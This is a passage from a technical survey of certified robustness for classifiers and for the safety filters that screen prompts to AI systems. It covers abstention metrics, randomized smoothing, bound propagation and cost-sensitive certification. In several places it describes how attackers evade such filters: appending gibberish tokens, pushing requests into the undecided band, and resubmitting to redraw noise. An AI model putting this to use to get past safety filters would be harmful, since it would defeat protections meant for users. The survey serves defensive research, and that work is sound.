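If K is too small, the ⊥ output scores too low and the network gives labels where it should abstain, so the guarantee fails. Leino and colleagues estimate K by power iteration, which approaches the right value over many repetitions, and they say it must converge before anyone relies on the certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* objects that power iteration does not guarantee soundness.

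The figures such papers publish are not enough to calculate selective risk. On CIFAR-10, one of Leino and colleagues' networks classifies 77.0% of test images correctly, and 58.4% of test images are both correctly classified and certified. The network may also certify any share of the 23.0% it gets wrong, from none to all, so coverage could be anywhere from 58.4% to 81.4%, and selective risk from 0 to 28%.

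Leino and colleagues hope that the strip where the classifier abstains will contain only inputs that never occur in practice. This is plausible for photographs, but with text, real questions fall into the strip. If ε is one replaced word, a globally robust filter that flags the question about killing a person cannot pass the one about killing a process. It must either flag that question, which is a false positive, or abstain on it.

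A related method trains a network with an explicit "abstain" class and certifies that every altered copy of an input gets either the correct label or that class. Sheikholeslami and colleagues introduced a certified detector of this kind in 2021. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gives the network several abstain classes and reports better trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Adding classes was not enough on its own, and the training method also had to encourage the network to make full use of them.

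### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computation, rejecting a suspicious input is easier than labelling it correctly only by a factor of two in the size of the attack. Tramèr calls a detector robust on an input if it labels the unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within distance ε. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

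Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is just as reliable against attacks of size ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input it received for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the untouched original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The label is correct because any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

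The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that resists attacks of size ε/2, a detector can search all inputs within ε/2 of the one it received and reject if any gets a different label. This detector resists attacks of size ε, but its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy because it rejects unperturbed inputs near the boundary. Tramèr notes that a certified classifier does approximately this without the search, but it also rejects inputs whose neighbors all share a label if it cannot prove that they do.

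Searching all the inputs within a given distance is intractable for a neural network, so the classifier cannot be run in practice. Tramèr's case that detection is hard in practice therefore also assumes that unlimited computation would not make classifiers much more robust. He argues that the known obstacle is a shortage of data, as in the proof by Schmidt and colleagues, and his construction needs no more training data than the detector already used. The assumption is reasonable but unproven. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks where computation limits robust learning, and the theorem implies nothing about detectors for those tasks.

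Tramèr uses the result mainly to check published claims about detectors. For each of 14 detectors, he worked out what classifier the published figures would imply, and in 12 cases it was far better than any that existed. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy for its detector on CIFAR-10 against attacks of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and later attacks broke a number of the detectors.

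Results for certified methods closely fit the factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of 4/255, and the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% for changes of 8/255. When the changes were twice as large, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that his theorem matters less for certified methods, since anyone with unlimited computation could certify a robust classifier by checking every altered input. The match also involves only two methods, from 2020 and 2021, and a better method of proof could break it.

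The proof requires a distance that is the same from x to x′ as from x′ to x, and going through a third input must never make it shorter. The number of replaced words meets both conditions. A threat model in which the attacker can only append text doesn't meet the first, so the proof doesn't establish the factor of two for the filters that Kumar and colleagues certify.

A limit on classifiers facing attacks of a given size also applies to detectors facing attacks twice as large. (Tramèr's text says half as large, but his theorem supports only the doubled size.) The doubling isn't necessary in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because an attacked harmful input looks exactly like an untouched benign one. A detector that rejects the first also rejects the second, so their bound applies to detectors at the original attack size. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial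 Classification via Abstaining*, prove for a two-class problem that greater robustness means worse ordinary performance, whichever region the classifier abstains in.

Abstention can still help at a fixed attack size. If two classes are a distance g apart, a classifier that must always answer can resist attacks only up to g/2, while a detector that rejects everything between the classes can resist attacks up to nearly g. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies networks in which a small change to the input can move its internal representation a long way. It proves a hardness result for classifiers that must always answer, then proves that a simple rule that can abstain is robust. The rule gives an input the label of its nearest training example, or answers "don't know" if that example is further away than a set distance. A shorter distance makes the rule harder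 to fool but leaves more ordinary inputs undecided.

### One thousand benign prompts, counted five ways

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 benign prompts. It passes 900 with a certificate, labels 60 benign without a certificate, and flags 40. The error rate depends on what the system does with the 60 undecided prompts, or on how the evaluator scores them.

| Treatment of the 60 undecided prompts | Calculation | Error |
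|---|---|---|
| Pass them | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Leave them out of the count | 40 ÷ 940 | 4.3% |
| Charge a fixed cost of 0.2 for each | (40 + 12) ÷ 1,000 | 5.2% |
| Send them to a second check that wrongly blocks a quarter | (40 + 15) ÷ 1,000 | 5.5% |
| Block them | (40 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 10.0% |

If the system passes undecided prompts, its certificates on benign prompts have no effect on users, and 4.0% is the false-positive rate of the uncertified classifier. The figure does not show that the system could not rule out a disguised harmful request for 60 of the prompts. An evaluator who quotes both the 4.0% and a guarantee for everything that gets through is combining results from two different systems.

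The 4.3% is the selective risk, and it means little without the 94% coverage. A filter could abstain on every hard prompt, answer ten easy ones correctly and have a selective risk of zero.

Chow's method adds a fixed penalty c for each abstention, and someone has to choose c. At c = 0.2, this filter scores the same as one that flags 52 benign prompts and never abstains, although the 52 users refused by the second filter may not consider the two equivalent. The choice of c can produce any score from 4.0% (c = 0) to 10.0% (c = 1).

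A second check adds its own error rate, which operators can easily underestimate. A check that wrongly blocks 2% of all benign prompts may block a far larger share of these 60, because they are the difficult prompts that the first filter left undecided. The 5.5% also excludes the delay for the other 45 and the expense of the check. If the second check has no certificate, an attacker who can push a harmful prompt into the undecided group needs to defeat only that weaker check.

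Blocking undecided prompts gives the figure that matches certified accuracy, which is 90% on these prompts. It preserves the strongest guarantee, since every prompt that gets through has a certificate. It also makes abstention pointless as a third option, because undecided prompts are blocked just like flagged ones. The 10.0% error does not show how many of the refusals better proofs could remove. If the labels on all 60 undecided prompts are stable and the method was too loose to prove it, a tighter method would reduce the error to 4.0% without any change to the classifier.

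Whether blocking the 60 benign prompts is worthwhile depends on how many harmful prompts the filter also leaves undecided, so an evaluator needs to report both numbers.

### Scores that summarise the whole curve

Researchers who compare methods usually want one number that covers all thresholds. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over every level of coverage. Traub and colleagues show that AURC can rank methods wrongly. Selective risk divides by the number of inputs answered, so a single confident mistake dominates it when coverage is low.

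With 20 predictions in order of confidence, a mistake in first place adds about 0.18 to the AURC, one in second place adds about 0.13, and one in last place adds 0.0025. Swapping the two most confident predictions can therefore change the score more than removing several low-confidence mistakes. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that was more accurate than another and better at ranking its mistakes below its correct answers, yet had a worse AURC because of four confident failures out of 446. The images behind such failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the score partly measured labelling errors. The same problem would affect filters whose test prompts include disputed cases.

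Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all inputs instead:

generalized risk = wrong answers ÷ all inputs.

In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the generalized risk is 4.0% and the selective risk is 4.3%. The area under the generalized curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two random inputs, both are mislabeled, or only one is and it has the higher confidence. A mistake ranked first by confidence adds 0.05 to the AUGRC, and one ranked second adds 0.0475. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures, and the top three differed between the measures on five of the datasets. When the researchers resampled the test data, the rankings under each measure were stable.

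AUGRC still averages over thresholds that no operator would use, and in its basic form it weights a missed harmful prompt and a blocked benign one equally. Traub and colleagues allow other error weights and a restriction of the area to a relevant range of coverage. Tramèr ran into a similar limit with detectors, since some papers reported only a single area score, from which he could not derive a bound on robust accuracy.

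The choice of denominator also matters for new methods that approximate certificates. Randomized smoothing can require about 2,000 runs of the classifier for each input, so Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that needs less computation. They tune the test on a small set of unlabelled examples so that, on average, it approves inputs whose labels an attacker has flipped in at most a share α of all future inputs. An operator can use the test alone or also run the full certificate on the inputs it rejects, which recovers more approvals but saves less computation. Because α is a share of all inputs, an α of 5% allows up to 10% of approvals to be false if the test approves half of the inputs.

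The guarantee is also an average over all inputs and doesn't cover each class separately. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, an attacker could flip all their labels without exceeding an α of 5%. A filter's developer would have to tune the test on harmful prompts alone for α to limit the share of them that get through.

### Who bears the abstentions

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in which classifiers had learned misleading shortcuts. One contained 448,000 online comments labelled toxic or not, and the shortcut was whether a comment mentioned Christianity. Abstaining on low-confidence inputs raised average accuracy on every dataset, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On a dataset of sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group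 and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When the classifier sorted photographs of faces by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.

This happens because a shortcut makes the classifier confident in wrong answers. Abstention removes low-confidence answers, so many of the worst group's mistakes remain. When Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers to minimise the loss on the worst-off group, abstention improved accuracy for all groups, but this training needs group labels that a developer may not have.

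Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on the inputs that the classifier answered and left the question of who gets no answer to future work. For a filter, that question matters at least as much as accuracy. Suppose security professionals wrote 100 of the 1,000 benign prompts and 50 of the 60 undecided ones. The published abstention rate is 6%, but the filter would fail to decide half of their prompts and about 1% of everyone else's.

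### Matching the count to the deployment

A filter's false-positive rate should reflect what happens to users when the filter abstains. If the operator blocks undecided prompts, which might be sensible where one miss could be catastrophic, every benign abstention is a false positive, and the filter in the example has a rate of 10.0%. If a stronger check or a weaker model handles those prompts instead, the operator should report the error rate after that step and the share of prompts rerouted. If the operator lets undecided prompts through, it can quote the 4.0%, but it should claim a guarantee only for the harmful prompts that the filter is certified to keep flagging.

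When people review the undecided cases, staff time usually limits how many they can handle, so Chow's second criterion applies and the useful figure is the error rate at that level of abstention. A fixed cost per abstention makes sense when the operator can estimate it, for example from the reviewers' pay and the users' waiting time. Selective risk is useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it, such as a patient with a test result. AUGRC is the better of the two area measures for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold.

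Attack tests need a separate rule for counting abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) studies smoothed classifiers as a defence against attacks that extract private information from a model's answers. It reports abstentions when it measures certified attack sizes, because omitting them would overstate the guarantee. In its attack experiments, however, it forces the classifier to answer, because an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained. Safety filters need the same caution, so a developer who counts undecided prompts as blocked in an attack test should also count them as blocked for benign users.

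## What certification costs image classifiers

Published image benchmarks count abstentions in the strictest way, treating any image without a certificate as a failure. They provide the best-controlled evidence on the drawbacks of certification, because researchers test every method on the same photographs and mostly agree on what counts as a small change to one. Most results come from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

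Unless stated otherwise, the attack sizes below are Euclidean distances, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attack of size 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range or 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness steps.

### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, can certify any classifier without looking inside it. For images, the noise is a random change to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the winning label would get at least a share p of the votes if the number of copies were unlimited. Then no attack smaller than

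R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the label, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that separates off a share p of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. With p = 99% the radius is 1.16. At p = 50% it is zero, so the procedure abstains.

The formula works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie in the direction of the attack. An attack of size 0.5 then reduces the 90% vote to Φ(1.28 − 0.5/0.5), or 61%, which still wins, and an attack of size 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues show that a classifier with a straight boundary behaves exactly like this, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone.

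The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its share, p, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p could still be below 100%, so the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. With 2,000 copies, the limit is about 2.7σ. More noise raises these limits but also hides more of the picture.

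### Certifying by bounding the network

Other methods calculate how far an attack can move the numbers inside the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation, which it places at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. Each number that enters a layer of the network has a centre μ and a radius r, so it can lie anywhere between μ − r and μ + r. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b, then

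new centre = W × μ + b

new radius = |W| × r,

where |W| is the weights without their minus signs. Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of each interval. The result after the last layer, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines it, is a lower bound on the margin between the correct label's score and each rival's. If all these bounds are positive, the image has a certificate.

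The intervals are often much too wide. Suppose two numbers inside the network are copies of the same pixel, 0.5 ± 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the method adds the two radii and gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2, because it doesn't track that the two numbers are always equal. A similar problem occurs at a ReLU when the input interval includes both negative and positive numbers, because the method has to allow for the unit being on or off.

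Certified training optimises the network to classify correctly even under these pessimistic bounds. It can do this by separating the classes better, but also by narrowing the intervals, with smaller weights, fewer features that cancel out and fewer units that an attack could switch. These changes make the network simpler, so it loses more capacity when the bounds are looser. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier method that regularised networks so heavily that many weights became exactly zero. A smoothed network of the same size did better at all but the smallest radii.

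Tighter bounds can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) uses a technique called SABR, which propagates smaller intervals around attacked copies of each image. These intervals don't cover every possible attack, so they can't prove that a classifier is robust, but a verifier can do that after training. The paper credits the smaller intervals with raising both clean and certified accuracy, which suggests that loose bounds caused part of the original loss.

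Another approach limits K, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change. Leino and colleagues used K for their "no certificate" output. The simplest bound on K multiplies the limits for all the layers, and it quickly becomes too loose as depth grows. In Delattre and Cao's example with 110 layers, K is about 235 but the product is about 10¹⁰, which would make the certified radius about 40 million times too small. Building every layer so that it cannot increase distances keeps the product at 1 but restricts what the layers can do. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that an image filter working on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. Their network therefore combines shifts with rotations and reflections of its internal features, and they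 scaled this design to two billion parameters.

### The benchmark figures

With ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, classifies about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. The 110-layer network that Cohen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classifies about 94% correctly.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | about 76% | none |
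| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 60.0% | 56.1% at radius 0.14; 47.6% at 0.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% at radius 0.14 |
| Hu and colleagues, trained for radius 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% at radius 1.0 |
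| **CIFAR-10** | | |
| Ordinary 110-layer network | about 94% | none |
| Hu and colleagues, original images only | 85.0% | 73.2% at radius 0.14; 43.3% at 0.42 |
| Hu and colleagues, larger network and generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% at radius 0.14; 55.8% at 0.42 |

The 60.0% in the fifth row is accuracy at radius zero, where an image counts as a failure if no label provably gets more than half the vote.

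On CIFAR-10, the best network in the table has close to ordinary clean accuracy, but it can guarantee only 55.8% accuracy against an attack of size 0.42. On ImageNet, the gap remains wide. Networks with built-in limits need only one run per image and their certificates have no statistical error, but the smoothed ResNet-50's certified accuracy is 15 points higher at radius 0.14.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also report how many images get a certificate, whether or not the label is correct, which shows how often certificates protect wrong labels. At radius 0.14, 70.06% of images get a certificate and 56.08% are both certified and correct. The remaining 13.98% are certified with a wrong label, which is one certificate in five. At radius 0.75, 45.54% of images get a certificate, but only one in ten of those has a wrong label. Requiring a larger radius therefore removes certificates from wrong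 labels as well as correct ones.

### Noise, training and proof

Adding noise lowers accuracy even when no one attacks the classifier. In Cohen and colleagues' results, clean accuracy is about 9 percentage points below the ordinary ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25, 19 points below at σ = 0.5 and 32 points below at σ = 1.0. The smoothed ResNet-50 that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested loses 16 points at radius zero and only another 4 at a certified radius of 0.14, so most of the loss in this case comes from having to recognise noisy pictures.

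Part of the accuracy loss at radius zero is statistical, and an operator can recover that part with more computation. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, but on only 1% when it used 10,000.

Without suitable training, the noise would reduce accuracy far more. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers under attacks whose absolute changes to an image sum to at most 0.5. Networks trained without noisy images had a certified accuracy of 10.6%, about the same as guessing among ten categories. Networks trained on noisy images reached 55.7%, and a better proof for the same kind of noise raised this to 60.4%. The gain from training was therefore about ten times the gain from the better proof. Switching to uniform noise, which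 has its own proof, gave 69.8%.

Training for robustness can itself reduce clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same design, one to resist attacks of size about 0.2 and the other to resist attacks of up to 1.5. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the first and 41.0% for the second. Neither network was given noisy inputs, so the 16-point difference comes from the size of the attacks each was trained to resist.

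### A cheaper test that holds on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose an approximate test, which they call a proxy certificate, that needs only one run to decide whether to approve a label. To set it up, the developer runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and keeps those that fail to get one, since only these can cause a false approval. The developer then adds noise once to each of these images and finds the lowest confidence threshold that approves sufficiently few of them. In use, the system chooses a label by a vote over 50 noisy copies and approves it if the network's confidence on one more copy exceeds the threshold, which takes 51 runs instead of 2,000.

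How many approvals the developer can allow depends on the attack size r. If the operator tolerates a false-approval rate of α, the set-up has to meet the stricter limit

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

because the attacker can shift the noisy copies, as in the proof for smoothing. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit is 2.7%, so with 500 images at most 12 without a certificate may pass. At r = 0.5 the limit is 0.4%, which allows one. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to establish such a low rate, so the test must reject everything.

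At r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. At r = 0.5, the figures were 29.0% and 54.7%. Running the full certificate on the photographs the proxy rejects recovers the difference, but at r = 0.14 that still takes 829 runs per image on average.

The false-approval limit holds on average across images and across the possible sets of images used to set the threshold. No individual image has a guarantee, and a particular threshold can exceed the limit. In one test the false-approval rate was 5.79% against a target of 5%. The paper suggests the method for work that can tolerate some error, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the computationally demanding certificate.

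The test also assumes that inputs, before any tampering, come from the same distribution as the set-up images. People who attack a safety filter choose which harmful requests to send, so they can break this assumption without making any change that the threat model covers. They can also resubmit a request, which draws new noise each time.

### Many pixels and enclosed classes

The formula for the smoothing radius does not include the number of pixels, but the more pixels an image has, the smaller the change to each one that a given radius covers. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 numbers, so changing all of them by a small amount e moves the photograph a distance of √150,528 × e, or 388e. A radius of 1.0 therefore covers a change of only 0.0026 to every number, less than one brightness step. The attack size of 0.005 that Yang and colleagues list for larger photographs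 requires a radius of 1.9, and Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of images at radius 2.0. For CIFAR-10, the usual attack size of 0.031 requires a radius of 1.7.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a picture is four times as wide and tall in pixels, averaging each block of 16 pixels cancels a fourfold increase in σ, so the certified radius can also be four times as large. But the distance covered by a given change to every pixel also grows fourfold, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

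The loss can also fall unevenly on different classes. Smoothing doesn't move a straight boundary between two classes. But suppose one class fills a ball and the other surrounds it. In d dimensions, noise nearly always moves an input by about σ√d, which is 14 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25. If the ball's radius is less than 14, most noisy copies of even its central point land outside, and the smoothed classifier never returns the enclosed label. Training on noisy images can enlarge the enclosed region, but only by shrinking the region of the class around it.

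For a filter, the effect of smoothing depends on which class surrounds the other. If benign inputs surround a compact region of harmful ones, smoothing makes the filter miss harmful inputs. If questions about killing people surround a small group of benign questions about killing computer processes, smoothing tends to produce false positives, some of which may be certified. Averages on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have equal numbers of test images in every category, can hide such differences.

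### Narrowing the gap

Adding a denoiser, a model that removes the noise before the classifier sees the image, has produced the largest gains on ImageNet. The guarantee still holds because the smoothing proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the denoiser can count as part of it. Emmanouilidis and colleagues list two methods that use diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, as denoisers. These methods have certified accuracies of 54.3% and 67.0% at radius 1.0, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 37%. Certification took about 26 and 36 minutes per image, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary smoothing.

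Zargarbashi and colleagues put a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer. At radius 0.5, this system certified 68.4% of images, compared with 54.7% for the smoothed ResNet-50. But only 51.6% of images were both certified and correctly classified, so about a quarter of the system's certified predictions were wrong, compared with 13% for the ResNet-50. This may be because the denoiser sometimes turns a blurred shape into the same wrong object in most noisy copies of an image.

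Emmanouilidis and colleagues report even better CIFAR-10 results for their own classifier, with 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. These figures are not comparable with the others because they rely on an estimate, rather than a proven limit, of how quickly the encoder's output can change near each image.

More training data improves both clean and certified accuracy, as the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues suggests. When Hu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set, the clean accuracy of a network with 256 million parameters rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without the extra images, making the network larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at that radius. On ImageNet, which has many more photographs, larger networks raised both.

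Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, derive an upper limit on a smoothed classifier's error and a certified radius within which that limit holds. Both depend partly on how much each layer can stretch its input, so they add a training penalty on this stretching. They report better certified robustness for little extra computation. The limit can be far above the actual error, so the theory alone doesn't show how much accuracy the penalty saves.

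An operator could also combine a certified classifier with a more accurate ordinary one. The system would use the smoothed label if its radius is at least r and the ordinary network's label otherwise. On Zargarbashi and colleagues' figures for the ResNet-50 at r = 0.25, the smoothed classifier would label 64.9% of images and get 53.6% of all images right. If the ordinary network labelled half of the remaining images correctly, clean accuracy would be about 71%, compared with 60% for smoothing alone. But an attacker can push an image with a radius just above r into the group the ordinary network labels. Only images with a radius of at least 2r are safe from this, so guaranteed accuracy falls from 53.6% to 47.6%.

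### From photographs to prompts

The image results are more useful for showing where certification reduces accuracy than for predicting how much accuracy a safety filter would lose. The number of categories alone makes a large difference. The same network design by Hu and colleagues, trained without extra images, had 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 57.4% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 categories instead of 10. A filter with two labels might therefore lose much less accuracy than an ImageNet classifier. The benchmarks also count every mistake equally, so they give no false-positive rate.

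Not all of the methods carry over to text either. Delattre and Cao explain that attention, which transformers use to combine information from different words, has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Modified versions have a limit, but it grows with the length of the text and becomes useless for prompts of thousands of tokens. Hu and colleagues avoided attention for a similar reason. Smoothing works with any network, but normally distributed noise suits pixel values and not words, so certificates for text need noise such as random edits.

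Zargarbashi and colleagues include a small test of this kind, with a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. With the full certificate, certified accuracy fell from 91.0% when the attacker could insert nothing to 84.7% for one inserted token, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. The gibberish that attackers append to harmful requests can be longer than five tokens, and one example in Delattre and Cao's tutorial has six words.

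## Certifying only the direction that matters

The image benchmarks require every correct label to withstand an attack. A safety filter can manage with less, because people who tamper with a prompt want harmful content labelled benign and seldom want the reverse. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point out the same asymmetry in spam, malware, hate speech and financial fraud. A one-sided certificate covers only inputs that the filter labels harmful:

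cert(x) = 1 implies f(x′) = harmful for every x′ in B(x).

The filter promises nothing about inputs that it labels benign, so a small change may turn one of them into a flagged input.

A filter that certifies both harmful and benign labels can resist attacks only up to half the distance between the closest harmful and benign inputs. If only the harmful label needs a certificate, the decision boundary can run right beside the benign inputs, and the filter can resist attacks up to nearly the whole distance. Either way, benign prompts that an attacker could have produced from a certified harmful one remain false positives.

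### How much one direction saves

The model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, shows how much it helps to certify only one direction. As before, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the average of the weak features is centered three standard deviations to the correct side of zero. Without an attack, a filter that uses only this average flags 0.13% of benign inputs.

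Now let an attacker shift every weak feature of the harmful inputs by 2η, twice its mean, and leave benign inputs alone. The weak features of harmful inputs then follow exactly the same distribution as those of benign ones, and only the strong feature still tells the classes apart. Write a for the share of such inputs that a filter flags when the strong feature is +1, and b for the share that it flags when the strong feature is −1. Then

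attacked harmful inputs flagged: D = 0.95a + 0.05b

benign inputs flagged: F = 0.05a + 0.95b.

Multiplying the second line by 19 gives 0.95a + 18.05b, which is at least D. So F is at least D/19 for any filter, however well trained. A filter that keeps its false-positive rate at 0.13% catches at most 2.6% of the attacked harmful inputs. To catch 95% of them, it has to flag 5% of benign inputs, about 37 times as many. It flags these benign inputs even when nobody attacks.

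One-sided certification still helps a little here. If the attacker could tamper with benign inputs too, the filter would have to ignore the weak features and would miss 5% of untouched harmful inputs. If the attacker can tamper only with harmful inputs, the filter can flag any input whose strong feature or weak average is positive. It then flags 5.1% of benign inputs but misses only 0.01% of untouched harmful ones, so with equal numbers of each, its clean accuracy is 97.4% instead of 95%.

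Certifying only one direction reduces error more when the attacker is weaker. Suppose the attacker can move each weak feature by only η. If the attacker tampers with both classes, the weak features become useless and the filter is again wrong on 5% of each class. If the attacker tampers only with harmful inputs, the average of their weak features falls to zero, which is still three standard deviations above the benign average. A filter that moves its boundary between these two averages and also weighs the strong feature flags 2.1% of benign inputs and misses 2.1% of attacked harmful ones. Both rates are less than half the two-sided error, but the false-positive rate is still 16 times the averaging filter's 0.13% without an attack.

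### Putting a price on each mistake

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) let the developer use a cost matrix to specify which mistakes matter. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each wrong label. An entry of 0 means that it doesn't matter if an attacker causes that mistake. For a filter, the entry for harmful content labelled benign would be 1, and the entry for benign content labelled harmful would be 0. Entries can also reflect how serious a mistake is. In one test, loosely modelled on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque, the entry for changing a digit i to a larger digit j was (j − i)², so the entry for turning a 1 into a 9 was 64.

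Their training method starts from a certifier that computes a lower bound J on the margin between the true class and each wrong one. It then minimises

ordinary loss + α × average of log(1 + sum of C × e^(−J)),

where the average runs over inputs from each class with a non-zero cost, the sum runs over the wrong labels, and C is the cost of each. A mistake with zero cost drops out of the sum, so the network spends no capacity on preventing it. The number α sets how much the certificates count against clean accuracy.

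Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the same idea to the majority vote over noisy copies. Their certified radius compares the winning label only with the labels that would be costly:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(share of votes for the winner) − Φ⁻¹(largest share for a costly label)).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the votes split 60% for the correct label, 35% for a harmless confusion and 5% for a harmful one. The ordinary radius, which compares the winner with the runner-up, is 0.16. The cost-sensitive radius, which compares the winner with the harmful label, is 0.47.

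The table compares certified training that treats all mistakes alike with the cost-sensitive version. The last column gives the share of sensitive-class inputs certified against the costly mistakes. The first three rows come from Zhang and Evans, who allowed changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. The others come from Xin and colleagues, who allowed changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance.

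| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary → cost-sensitive | Sensitive inputs certified, ordinary → cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: a 4 must not become a 9 | 96.6% → 97.0% | 89.9% → 99.0% |
| MNIST: an even digit must not become any other digit | 96.6% → 97.2% | 86.9% → 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10: an animal must not become a vehicle | 68.2% → 73.4% | 83.3% → 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10: one class must not become any other | 65.4% → 67.5% | 22.3% → 54.8% |
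| Skin lesions: a malignant one must not become benign | 82.9% → 83.2% | 11.8% → 34.4% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, so at least part of the loss from ordinary certified training came from guarantees that these tasks did not need. But the gain depends on how many mistakes the developer can ignore. It was smallest for the even digits, where half of all possible mistakes counted, the same proportion as for a filter with two labels. Zhang and Evans also considered only values of α that kept clean error below 4% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10. Larger values gave more certificates but also more clean errors.

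With two labels, Xin and colleagues' certified radius is no larger than the ordinary one, as their theorem implies, because there is no harmless wrong label to exclude. The improvement on skin lesions therefore came from training, which weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

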